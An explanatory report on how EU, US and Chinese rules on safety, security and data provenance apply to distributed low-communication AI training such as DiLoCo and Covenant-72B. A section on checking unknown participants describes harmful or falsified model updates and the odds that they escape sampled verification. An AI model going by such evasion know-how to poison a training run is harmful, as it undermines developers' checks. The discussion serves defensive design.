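On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposal to use the same threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, as a safety cutoff in the United States. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that it was about 100 times below the leading models and could burden smaller developers to the advantage of richer ones. One language model in the European Commission's sample took 370,000 processor-hours for 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so 10²⁵ would take roughly 5.7 million hours on the same processors. At $2 an hour, the computing alone would cost about $11 million. Few volunteer projects could pay that, but a well-funded start-up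 could, so Sacks is right that the cutoff would affect more than the largest laboratories. The size of the burden would depend on the duties imposed on developers above the cutoff.

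## Control and security of the training process

Many of a provider's duties begin long before release, including planning and testing the model or system, documenting its development, and preventing theft and tampering. A company that trains in its own data centres can oversee all of this work directly, but a coordinator that relies on strangers' machines has to accept or reject work it did not see.

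### Design and testing of high-risk systems

Under clause 8.3 of CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286, the provider first determines what its system is for. It then turns the law's general provisions on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight into requirements that are complete, unambiguous, testable and consistent with one another. For example, it would replace "The system must be accurate", which is too vague, with "The system misses no more than 5% of lung tumours above 6 millimetres". The provider reviews these requirements before release and keeps the matching specifications in the technical documentation.

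Clause 8.4 separates verification, which compares the system with its specifications, from validation, which also establishes whether the requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. If the hospitals in case 2 test their model only on adults, it may meet every specification and still fail validation, because doctors will also use it on children. The test plan must describe the conditions precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test. The provider must finish validating the system, and any later modification, however small, before it goes on the market.

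Little of this depends on where the training took place, since a coordinator can test the combined model like any other. Clause 9.2, on suppliers, matters more for joint training. It covers model training and data annotation by outside parties, and it requires the provider to choose suppliers by documented criteria, such as past reliability, and to monitor them. Yet the draft only recommends that the provider tell suppliers what it expects, so a coordinator could comply without ever sending the hospitals the specifications it judges them against.

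The AI Act sets out the legal duties behind these clauses. Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, including the development method, the main design choices, any pre-trained components from third parties, the computing resources, and dated and signed test reports. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, the provider's security measures must address attempts to manipulate the training data or pre-trained components.

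Article 15 does not mention manipulated updates. It refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", whereas a hospital that sends a harmful update is an authorised participant. A provider would be unwise to rely on that gap, because a model damaged by such an update will probably still fail the accuracy and robustness requirements.

### Commitments for models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice expands these provisions into detailed commitments.

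A signatory writes a framework stating how it will assess risks and which levels it will accept. It evaluates the model during training at points set in advance, for example whenever training compute reaches a certain amount. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Around the time of release, it gives the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The responsibilities under Commitment 8 also apply during training, so someone must have the authority and resources to act on a bad result.

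Commitment 6 covers security. The signatory states which attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders. For weights it has not released, the chapter's appendix lists specific measures:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- access controls, with an alert if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device
- encryption in storage and in transit
- background checks on people who could obtain access
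- independent security reviews

A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. Its commitment ends when it publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

### NIST's recommendations

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST SP 800-218A, July 2024) extends NIST's general framework for secure software to AI. It is meant for companies that produce models, build systems on them or buy those systems. It recommends that developers give each person and program only the access they need, keep weights separate from training data, and check the data for signs of tampering before using it. To protect the weights, NIST suggests safeguards such as encryption, digital signatures and requiring several people to approve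 sensitive actions.

This guidance is advisory, and it did not bind private developers even before January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 Biden executive order on AI that had asked for it. It also has no separate practices for joint training. A coordinator can follow it on its own servers but has no obvious way to apply it to a machine in a stranger's building.

| Measure | Source | Status |
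|---|---|---|
| Testable requirements, test plans and validation before release | Draft of EN 18286, clauses 8.3 and 8.4 | Requirement of a voluntary standard that supports Article 17 of the AI Act |
| Technical documentation; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Articles 11 and 15 of the AI Act | Legal duty for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Evaluation, risk assessment and cybersecurity | Article 55 of the AI Act | Legal duty for models with systemic risk, since August 2025 |
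| Specific controls on unreleased weights | Code of practice, Commitment 6 | Voluntary commitment |
| Telling suppliers the provider's specifications | Draft of EN 18286, clause 9.2 | Recommendation |
| Minimal access; integrity checks on data and weights | NIST SP 800-218A | Recommendation |

### How low-communication training works

Whether a distributed project can take these measures depends on how its machines cooperate. Most recent projects use some version of the following procedure:

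1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the weights.
2. Each trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each calculates the difference between the starting weights and its new ones. This difference is its update.
4. Each compresses the update and sends it.
5. The coordinator, or every participant separately, averages the updates and applies the result to the starting weights.
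6. Everyone continues from the new weights, and the next round begins.

With *M* participants, the last three steps come down to

new weights = old weights − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₘ*) / *M*

where each Δ is one participant's update and α sets how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, everyone simply continues from the average of the participants' copies.

Compression can greatly reduce traffic. The software behind Covenant-72B divides the weights into groups of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each group. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so compression reduces each group from 131,072 bits at full precision to 896, a factor of 146. Each participant keeps the changes it did not send and adds most of their value to its next update, so a small change that persists will eventually reach the other participants.

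The price is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average resembles the result of training together less closely.

### DiLoCo and INTELLECT-1

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced this approach to language models in 2023 under the name DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". With eight groups of machines, they matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Besides averaging the updates, their method carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, a technique called momentum. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this greatly improved the model.

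In 2024, the INTELLECT-1 project used DiLoCo outside the laboratory. Up to 14 participants, whom the organisers had approved in advance, trained the model on 112 processors and synchronised every 100 steps. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each exchange took about 8.3 minutes after 38 minutes of computing, so the processors were computing about 82% of the time. In the same researchers' tests, INTELLECT-1 correctly answered 32.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%.

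### Covenant-72B

Participants in Covenant-72B did not need approval to join. They registered on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors in digital tokens, and could leave at any time. But each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are data-centre hardware.

Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training followed by an exchange that took 70 seconds on average. The machines therefore spent 94.5% of the time training, although the model was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues give these figures for connections of at most 500 megabits per second. That speed is hard to reconcile with the compression they describe, which yields updates of about 2 gigabytes. Downloading twenty of those would take around ten minutes, so either the connections were faster or the speed should be in megabytes per second.

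On average, 24 participants submitted updates each round, and the system used updates from about 17 of them, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. The true number may be higher because Lidin and colleagues counted accounts, and accounts can change hands.

The number of participants also affected the design. It meant that the run would need longer to reach its target, so partway through the team held the learning rate (the size of the training steps) constant for 13,500 steps. Later, when progress stalled, the team reduced α from 1 to 0.65. Technical documentation for such a model should explain both decisions, which the team made during the run and could not have documented beforehand.

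The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B (65.6%) and LLM360 K2 (65.5%). On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, it scored 80.6%, below their 84.3% and 82.9%. The models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distributed training. The run shows that strangers can produce a model about as good as LLaMA-2, a respectable centralised model from 2023, which is impressive but still far behind the strongest models of 2026.

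### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo to cope with machine failures. In the original DiLoCo, all participants wait for the slowest one. In Decoupled DiLoCo, several groups of chips called learners train independently, and a central program merges their work. At each step, the program merges one of the model's 24 fragments. It needs a report from only one learner to proceed, although it waits briefly for others. A learner that breaks down misses some merges and catches up when it returns.

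Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the design by simulating failures among 1.2 million chips. Each chip fails once a year on average, so one fails somewhere in the system about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can keep running without its broken parts. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), makes the advantage look larger by using the 27% figure for a conventional system that can't keep running without them.

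Under these simulated failures, a model with 5 billion weights performed about as well as with conventional training, averaging 69.8% against 69.7% on text tests and 58.6% against 59.4% on image tests. The largest model in the paper has 9 billion weights, but the announcement also describes one with 12 billion, which Google trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

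The brief wait for other learners was essential. In an experiment with chips of different speeds, the average image score was 37.6% when the program waited for all eight learners, 37.0% when it waited briefly, and 25.7% when it didn't wait. A coordinator that leaves out slow participants too readily can therefore damage the model even if everyone is honest.

Every learner belonged to Google, so the experiment resembles case 1. The central program gives more influence to learners that have processed more data, relying on each learner's own count. Trusting these counts is reasonable inside one company, but a coordinator working with strangers would need to check them.

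### Checking the work of unknown participants

A coordinator can score each update by its effect. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had tried on a model with 1.2 billion weights. A validator, a trusted checking program, measures the model's error on a small sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of the update, and measures again:

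score = error before − error after

If the error falls from 2.400 to 2.397, the score is 0.003. Single scores fluctuate a lot, so Gauntlet ranks participants over many rounds, much as chess ratings do. It also assigns each participant its own portion of the data. An update trained on that portion should reduce the error more there than on a random sample, while a copied update should not.

Ideally, the coordinator would score updates on held-out data, which no participant has used for training. Gauntlet draws both samples from the training data, so its scores are a weaker measure of how the model handles new text. Lidin and colleagues report no error rate for detecting dishonest participants. In a simulation with three participants, the one that processed twice as much data correctly received a higher rating, and one that had fallen three rounds behind received a lower rating. The researchers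 acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go unnoticed, and that a single bad update could do harm before the sender's rating drops. A good score means only that an update helped on the sample, and the update could still have changed the model's behaviour on subjects the sample didn't contain.

Another approach is to repeat some of the work. The checker takes the recorded weights from the start of a task, performs the same computation and compares the results. The scheme in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) allows small differences between the results, because different processors round numbers slightly differently. The more work the checker repeats, the more computing resources it needs. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that duplicating everything takes up half of the available resources.

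Sampling is cheaper but leaves a chance of escape. If a coordinator repeats a random share *q* of the tasks and a participant falsifies *n* of them, the chance that every false result escapes is

(1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

If 5% of tasks are checked, someone who cheats 100 times has a 0.6% chance of avoiding detection, while someone who cheats once has a 95% chance. Sampling is therefore good at catching people who habitually skip paid work, but it usually misses a single harmful update. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject it for their setting because some manipulation can ruin a run within a few steps. An exact match also doesn't show that the data were sound, because the checker repeats the computation on the same data.

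Robust averaging limits the damage from updates that pass the other checks. Covenant-72B scales contributions relative to the median size in the round. In a round of 20, this gives an update a thousand times larger than the others about a twentieth of the influence, instead of almost all of it. In the earlier experiment, Lidin and colleagues used a similar method and saw much less disruption from bad updates, but they give no figure for the harm that remained. The method did not slow training in simulations where everyone cooperated. It controls only the size of updates, so a group of participants who all push in the same direction can still move the model.

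Some designs give each machine only a few layers of the model, and the machines pass intermediate results along a chain, so there is no complete update to score. SENTINEL places trusted checkers between the machines to compare each result with a running average of earlier ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested it with up to 176 machines and models of up to 4 billion weights, and report F1 scores above 90%. F1 combines the share of flagged machines that were manipulating results with the share of manipulating machines that were flagged. If both are 90%, one in ten flagged machines is innocent and one in ten manipulating machines goes undetected. Weak manipulation may go undetected, though it also does less harm. The result depends on honest checkers, an initial period with only honest participants, and an honest majority at every stage of the chain.

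An attested processor produces a signed statement of which software it has loaded, and the coordinator uses it to check that this is the approved version. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the checker repeats the recorded work inside a protected environment with attestation. Covenant-72B did not use attested hardware, so that run provides no measurement of its overhead for training at this scale. Attestation can show that the right program ran, but the owner of the machine could still have fed it bad data, and the coordinator has to trust the manufacturer.

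Mathematical proofs of correct computation would remove the need for that trust, but according to *Game of Coding* (2026), producing such a proof can take more resources than the computation itself, so the method can't currently be used for large training runs.

For a provider, the most practical choice is to combine scoring with robust averaging, adding repeated samples where the coordinator has access to the data. Gauntlet's ratings resemble the supplier monitoring in clause 9.2 of the draft, since they build up a history of each participant's reliability. But no harmonised standard specifies an acceptable error rate, and Gauntlet has no published error rate.

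### Protecting weights that every participant holds

Under the code of practice, a signatory should know every device that holds its unreleased weights. In Covenant-72B, each participant kept a full copy, so at least 70 parties had the model on their machines at some point. A coordinator could list their accounts, but it could not inspect their buildings, check their employees' backgrounds or make them delete their copies. Encrypting the weights in transit gives very little protection if an outsider can join without approval and receive the current version.

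Covenant-72B avoided the conflict by publishing its intermediate and final weights under an open licence. The commitment on security ends once anyone can download the model. This is reasonable for a model of modest ability, but if the model has systemic risk, publishing an intermediate version may itself count as placing the model on the market. The provider would then have to assess the risks of that version before publishing it. Giving the weights to anyone who registers is close to a release even without a public download, but neither the Act nor the code addresses this.

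A project that wants to keep its weights confidential can admit only participants it has vetted and bind them by contract, as the hospitals in case 2 might. It can also require hardware that decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the processor, or avoid giving any participant the whole model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a design that divides a model into blocks, each with its own training task. A participant trains one block, and a coordinator assembles the blocks.

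The company's best small model came close to a conventionally trained one, with an error of 1.36 against 1.32 on a standard collection of text. The company reported these results itself, and they are weak evidence about a model with 72 billion weights. Splitting the model also gives limited protection, because the participants together still hold every block and could reassemble the model if they cooperated. One person with enough accounts could do the same. To prevent this, the coordinator has to limit who receives which block, which again requires knowing who the participants are.

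In case 1, the company can follow the code's measures as written. It can register its three data centres, encrypt the links between them and restrict access at every site, although it has more places to protect than a company with one data centre.

### Keeping a history while participants come and go

For traceability, the rules require the provider of a high-risk system to document how it developed the system, which is easier than reproducing the training. The draft of EN 18286 also requires the provider to identify each version and link it to the documentation, and recommends a link to the datasets. Tests must be reproducible, but neither the draft nor Annex IV of the Act requires a provider to repeat the entire training run and arrive at the same weights.

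Google's Decoupled DiLoCo is unpredictable by design, because the learners that contribute to each merge depend on which machines are working at that moment. The system therefore logs which learners contributed to each merge, how much data each had processed, and when machines failed or returned. By following this log, Douillard, Rush and colleagues can repeat a run and obtain weights that are identical to the last bit. A training run can therefore be recorded exactly even when its participants change, as long as one organisation controls the software, the data and the machines.

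When strangers train a model together, part of the training history is missing. In the first Gauntlet run, participants could alter the training program to suit their equipment, and Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that participants had processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens in total. Nobody can replay a participant's local training without knowing which program and data that participant used.

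If the coordinator keeps the starting weights, every accepted update, and the settings for each merge, it can reconstruct all later versions of the shared model. It could then find the round in which a fault appeared and restart training from the version before that round. For a run like Covenant-72B, with roughly 5,500 rounds, 17 updates per round, and 2 gigabytes per update, the archive would be about 190 terabytes. A company can easily afford that much storage, and a well-funded volunteer project probably can too.

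Such an archive would show what each account contributed and when, but not how the sender produced it. For a high-risk system, an authority would probably want more, because Annex IV covers the data and development methods as well as the result. The coordinator would have to collect this information from participants before they leave.

### Duties at the size of Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is probably a general-purpose model, but its training compute is far below the threshold for systemic risk. If it is on the EU market, its provider needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The provider probably doesn't need technical documentation for the authorities, because the open licence and public weights suggest that the open-source exemption applies. The AI Act doesn't require this provider to keep the weights secret, test for dangerous capabilities or verify the work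 of participants. The provider can choose to follow NIST's recommendations or the code's safety chapter.

The position changes if a company builds a high-risk system on the model, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company must show that its system is accurate, robust and secure, and must document the pre-trained model inside it. It can test the model's behaviour thoroughly, but it will struggle to explain what 70 or more largely unknown participants did during training, and the model's provider may have no record of this to share.

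A training run would need about 21 times as much compute as Covenant-72B to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If each participant worked at the same pace for the same time, this would take around 350 contributing participants per round instead of 17, each with at least eight processors. Nobody has shown that the method works with so many participants. Douillard, Rush and colleagues saw a slight loss of quality with 16 learners on a small model, though they expect larger models and more data to reduce it.

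Above that threshold, the duties for systemic risk would apply and the open-source exemption would not. Even if the provider signed the code, its detailed rules on unreleased weights might not apply, because a volunteer model of that size could well be less capable than the best model already available for download. That exception exists only in the code, so Article 55 would still require adequate cybersecurity, and neither the Act nor the code defines what is adequate when hundreds of strangers hold the weights.

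## Data provenance

An archive of updates would let a coordinator rebuild every version of a model but would not show which texts or images the participants trained on. For that, the coordinator needs data provenance, the record of where data came from, who held them and how they changed.

ISO/IEC 42001 takes its description of a data provenance record from ISO 8000-2, a vocabulary for data quality. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text unchanged. Under its guidance, the record can cover the creation, update, transcription, abstraction and validation of data, and transfers of control over the data. Organisations can also record data sharing and transformations.

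A full provenance record has a dated entry for each step in a file's history, with the name of whoever carried it out. For example, a hospital might make a chest scan, a clerk might copy the patient's age from a paper form into the file, and a second radiologist might confirm the diagnosis. The hospital might then give the file to a research institute, which reduces the resolution. If the diagnosis later proves wrong, the institute can use the record to find out who confirmed it and look at the other scans that person checked.

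### Provenance, quality, representativeness and rights

A dataset with a complete record can still be poor training data. A hospital might document every step in the history of 10,000 scans that all come from men over 60, but a model trained on them may fail on young women. Good data can also lack a record. A researcher might find a disk of sharp, correctly labelled scans from patients of all ages, left behind by a colleague who has since died, and nobody knows where the scans came from or whether the patients agreed to their use.

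A provenance record also does not create a right to use the data. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, may log exactly when it copied a newspaper's archive, along with the newspaper's notice forbidding this. That record would mainly help the newspaper bring a legal claim over the copying.

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Where did the data come from, and what has happened to them since? |
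| Quality | Are the entries correct, complete and fit for the purpose? |
| Representativeness | Do the data resemble the people and situations the system will meet? |
| Right to use | Do the law and any agreements allow this use? |

The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 likewise lists provenance, data rights, accuracy and representativeness as separate topics, but they are not independent in practice. When provenance is missing, data rights are the hardest of the others to settle. An expert can still check the labels on the dead colleague's scans by looking at them, but nobody can establish the right to use the scans without knowing where they came from.

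### ISO/IEC 42001 and the ISO/IEC 5259 series

Four of the data controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 cover the acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation of data. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001 and ISO 9001 Can Help* reproduces control A.7.5, which requires an organisation to "define and document a process for recording the provenance" of its data. The process must cover the life cycles of both the data and the AI system.

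The control does not specify a minimum content for the record. The guidance recommends only that organisations consider whether they need to verify provenance, depending on the source, content and use of the data. A volunteer project could probably satisfy an auditor if its core team had every contributor fill in a form and filed the answers without checking them.

Control A.7.3, on acquisition, comes with a more useful list of details an organisation can document, including the quantity of data, the kind of source (internal, purchased, shared, open or synthetic), known biases, earlier uses, and rights such as copyright. Earlier uses are easy to forget, and they matter when several parties have held the data.

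The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning, and provenance is only a small part of it. Part 2 contains the quality model and its measures. Part 3 contains requirements for managing quality, but it "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics", according to the scope on the Lithuanian Standards Board's project page, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*. Part 4 describes a process for preparing, labelling and evaluating data, including data from different sources, according to the board's page for that part, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*. This makes Part 4 relevant to joint training, but it is a framework for an organisation's own work and does not divide tasks among several organisations.

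CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report that maps these standards, defines data governance as the "execution and enforcement of authority" over data assets. A company has that authority over its own files, but the core team of a volunteer project decides which data to accept and has very little authority over how volunteers collected it.

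### Article 10, EN 18286 and prEN 18284

Article 10 of the AI Act makes provenance a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. They must manage their training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. Their practices must address how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They must also address labelling and cleaning, the assumptions behind the data, possible biases, and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete.

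Annex IV extends the duty to the technical documentation, in which the provider must describe the provenance of its datasets, how it obtained and selected the data, and how it labelled and cleaned them. In case 2, the coordinator would have to state that the scans came from twelve hospitals, which had made them to treat patients, and identify who added the labels. It can do this without receiving any scans, but it must then rely on what the hospitals report unless it finds a way to check data it is not allowed to inspect.

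Clause 8.5 of CEN-CENELEC's draft EN 18286 requires the provider to have procedures for acquiring, collecting, analysing, labelling, storing, filtering, mining, aggregating and retaining data. The provider must also define processes for data requirements, planning, preparation and decommissioning. The clause does not contain the word "provenance". A provider would presumably record the data's origin under acquisition and collection, and Article 10 requires that record anyway, but a provider that worked only from the clause's list could overlook it.

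Clause 9.2 of the draft is stricter about outside suppliers. It requires the provider to ensure and document that externally supplied data remain within the control of its quality management system. The provider must decide which controls to apply to the supplier and which to the data. It can use both kinds with a hospital that has signed an agreement, but only controls on the data are realistic for an anonymous volunteer, and these work poorly if the data never leave the volunteer's machine.

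Clause 8.5 also requires a mechanism for destroying or archiving unused data when the provider retires a system. A coordinator can delete its own files but would need the participants' cooperation to delete theirs, and a hospital may have legal reasons to keep its patients' scans.

Clause 8.5 covers how a provider manages its data. A separate standard, prEN 18284, covers the datasets themselves but is still unfinished. According to the abstract on the German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial Intelligence - Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, prEN 18284 covers design choices, collection and preparation, and contains metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Those four properties correspond closely to the quality criteria in Article 10. The abstract does not mention provenance, though the provisions on collection may cover it. If they do not,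 a provider could measure its data against a harmonised standard and still have to work out for itself how detailed its records of the data's origin must be.

### The public summary of training content

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to describe their data in two documents. The first is confidential technical documentation for the authorities, which under Annex XI covers the type and provenance of the data and how the provider selected and cleaned them. The second is a public summary, required by Article 53(1)(d), which must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

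The summary covers all training data, copyrighted or not, from every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. Its first part identifies the provider and the model and gives the size of the data for each type of content in very broad ranges. For text, the provider ticks less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. INTELLECT-1, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would fall into the same range as a model trained on 2 billion.

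The second part lists the sources. The provider must disclose more about some types of source than others, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

| Source | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether such licences exist, and the type of content |
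| Other private datasets from third parties | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Data scraped from the web | Crawlers, their behaviour and purpose, dates, types of site, and a list of the largest domains |
| Data from users of the provider's services | The services and the type of content |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated them, with links to their summaries where available |
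| Anything else | A description in words |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for one type of content. For scraped data, the provider lists the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A provider that scrapes 100,000 domains must therefore list 10,000 of them, or 1,000 if it is a small or medium-sized company.

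The third part describes how the provider respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content. The template does not require a list of individual works or the exact mix of sources. A novelist can therefore learn that a provider scraped a site that hosts pirated books, but not whether her own book was among them. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rightsholders' questions about domains missing from the list. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and can fine it if not, but it will not check the training data work by work.

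By the time the model reaches the EU market, the provider must publish the summary on its website and wherever the model is distributed. A project that publishes weights during training, as Covenant-72B did, may have to publish a summary with the first set, months before it knows what later volunteers will contribute.

If a provider trains a released model on new data that make its training data summary out of date, it must update the summary. The European Commission requires this update every six months, or sooner if the new data require a "materially significant" change to the summary. A project that releases new weights every week would not need a new summary each time. It would probably need an early update if it added a large collection of medical texts to a model trained on news, but the Commission gives no numerical threshold for a significant change.

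### The copyright policy

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under the 2019 Copyright Directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. For works published online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Websites commonly use robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers should not visit. The policy must explain how the provider finds and respects these reservations.

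The copyright chapter of the code of practice turns this into commitments. Signatories agree not to bypass paywalls, to keep their crawlers away from sites that authorities have recognised as persistent infringers, to follow robots.txt, to take steps against infringing outputs, and to name a contact for complaints. The crawling commitments cover only crawlers that signatories run or have others run for them. They would cover a volunteer who scrapes websites on the core team's instructions, but apparently not one who brings a collection he made years ago for another purpose. The statutory duty has no such limit, and the template also has a field for the opt-outs that third parties respected when compiling datasets for the provider.

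Both duties still apply to models released as open source, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report on the Act's enforcement, confirms. However, the open-source exemption covers the technical documentation, which is where the Act mentions provenance by name. For many volunteer models, the law will therefore require no account of the data more detailed than the public summary.

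### China's training-data standards

China published three national standards on generative AI in April 2025, and they took effect that November. GB/T 45652 covers the security of data for pre-training and fine-tuning, GB/T 45674 covers data labelling, and GB/T 45654 sets basic security requirements for services, including their training data. The "T" marks a standard as recommended, but the authorities have used the basic requirements to assess services that companies must register before offering them to the public.

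The Chinese approach includes a numerical test for rejecting a data source, which all the European texts lack. The test comes from TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document on which GB/T 45654 builds. Before collecting data from a source, the developer examines a sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The developer repeats the check after collection. Staff must also inspect at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set, of which at least 96% must pass. These figures come from the 2024 document, and a developer should check them against the 2025 standards before relying on them.

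The result depends a good deal on the size of the sample. Suppose that 8% of the documents in a source are prohibited, so that the developer ought to reject it. If the developer examines 100 of them, the chance of finding no more than five prohibited ones, and so of accepting the source by mistake, is

Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.08*ᵏ* × 0.92¹⁰⁰⁻*ᵏ* ≈ 0.18, for *k* from 0 to 5

With a sample of 1,000, the chance of accepting it falls well below one in a thousand.

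TC260-003 requires a developer to have a licence for open data, a contract for purchased data and collection records for data it gathers itself. If a supplier cannot show where its data came from, the developer should not use the data. This is simpler and stricter than the control in ISO/IEC 42001, under which an organisation could document that a dataset's origin is unknown and still use it.

| Text | Record of origin | Numerical limits | Main reader |
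|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A documented process for recording provenance | None | Managers and auditors |
| Draft of EN 18286 | Procedures for acquisition and other operations | None | Provider and authorities |
| Article 10 and Annex IV | Origin, collection, selection and, for personal data, original purpose | None | Authorities |
| EU public summary | Sources by category | 3% for large datasets; 5% or 10% of domains | Anyone |
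| TC260-003 and its successors | Licence, contract or collection record for each source | Reject a source above 5% prohibited content | Developer and authorities |

The European numbers determine what a provider must disclose, while the Chinese numbers determine what data it may use. The 5% rule also serves censorship, because China's prohibited categories include political content, such as material that threatens state power or violates "core socialist values". A European legislator therefore could not simply copy it. The rule also does not measure accuracy or representativeness, so a source of bland, outdated and one-sided texts would pass easily.

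### How well developers document their data

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for published EU summaries of training content in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In a wider search, they found four, along with a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but was not presented as a summary.

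They scored all five on 242 criteria, such as whether the provider's name and contact details were present. Each criterion received a score of 1, 0.5 or 0, and more important information carried more weight. "Transparency" combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while "usefulness" reflects how easily a reader can find and understand the information.

| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
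|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Blankvoort and colleagues say that they averaged the section scores, but the published totals do not match. For example, SmolLM3's five section scores for usefulness, one of which is zero, average about 70%, but its published total is 86%. One person did the scoring and then reviewed it with a second, so their lack of disagreement is weak evidence that the scores are reliable. Microsoft may not have had to comply yet for Phi-4, because it released the model before August 2025 and such models have until August 2027 to comply.

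The scores describe the documents, not the data behind them. Bria AI scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. The evaluators had no access to the training data, so a tidy summary that left out a source could also have scored well.

Still, the study shows that small teams can complete the template. SpeakLeash is an open collaboration project, so it is a closer model for the volunteers in case 3 than any large company. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, reported that the leading developers had still published nothing. Both findings date from before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

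Older evidence suggests that even basic facts about models are commonly poorly documented. A study of models on Hugging Face by Liang and others, cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, found that only 44.2% had a model card, the usual page describing a model.

Better summaries would not satisfy every critic. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that a list of a dataset's contents does not reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind the dataset. The list may be enough for a publisher that wants to know whether a developer scraped its site. But someone trying to understand why a model does badly in Polish would also need to know which Polish texts the developer discarded, and why. In a volunteer project, that question may have hundreds of answers, because each contributor may have filtered the data differently.

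### Case 3: a public dataset and volunteers' contributions

Suppose that the core team in case 3 uses a shared public dataset and lets volunteers add their own data. The team can easily identify the shared dataset by giving its name and a link. If it has 900 billion tokens and volunteers bring forty other public datasets of 2.5 billion each, the public data total 1 trillion tokens and the threshold for a large dataset is 30 billion. The team must then name only the shared dataset and can describe the other forty, which make up a tenth of the text, in general terms.

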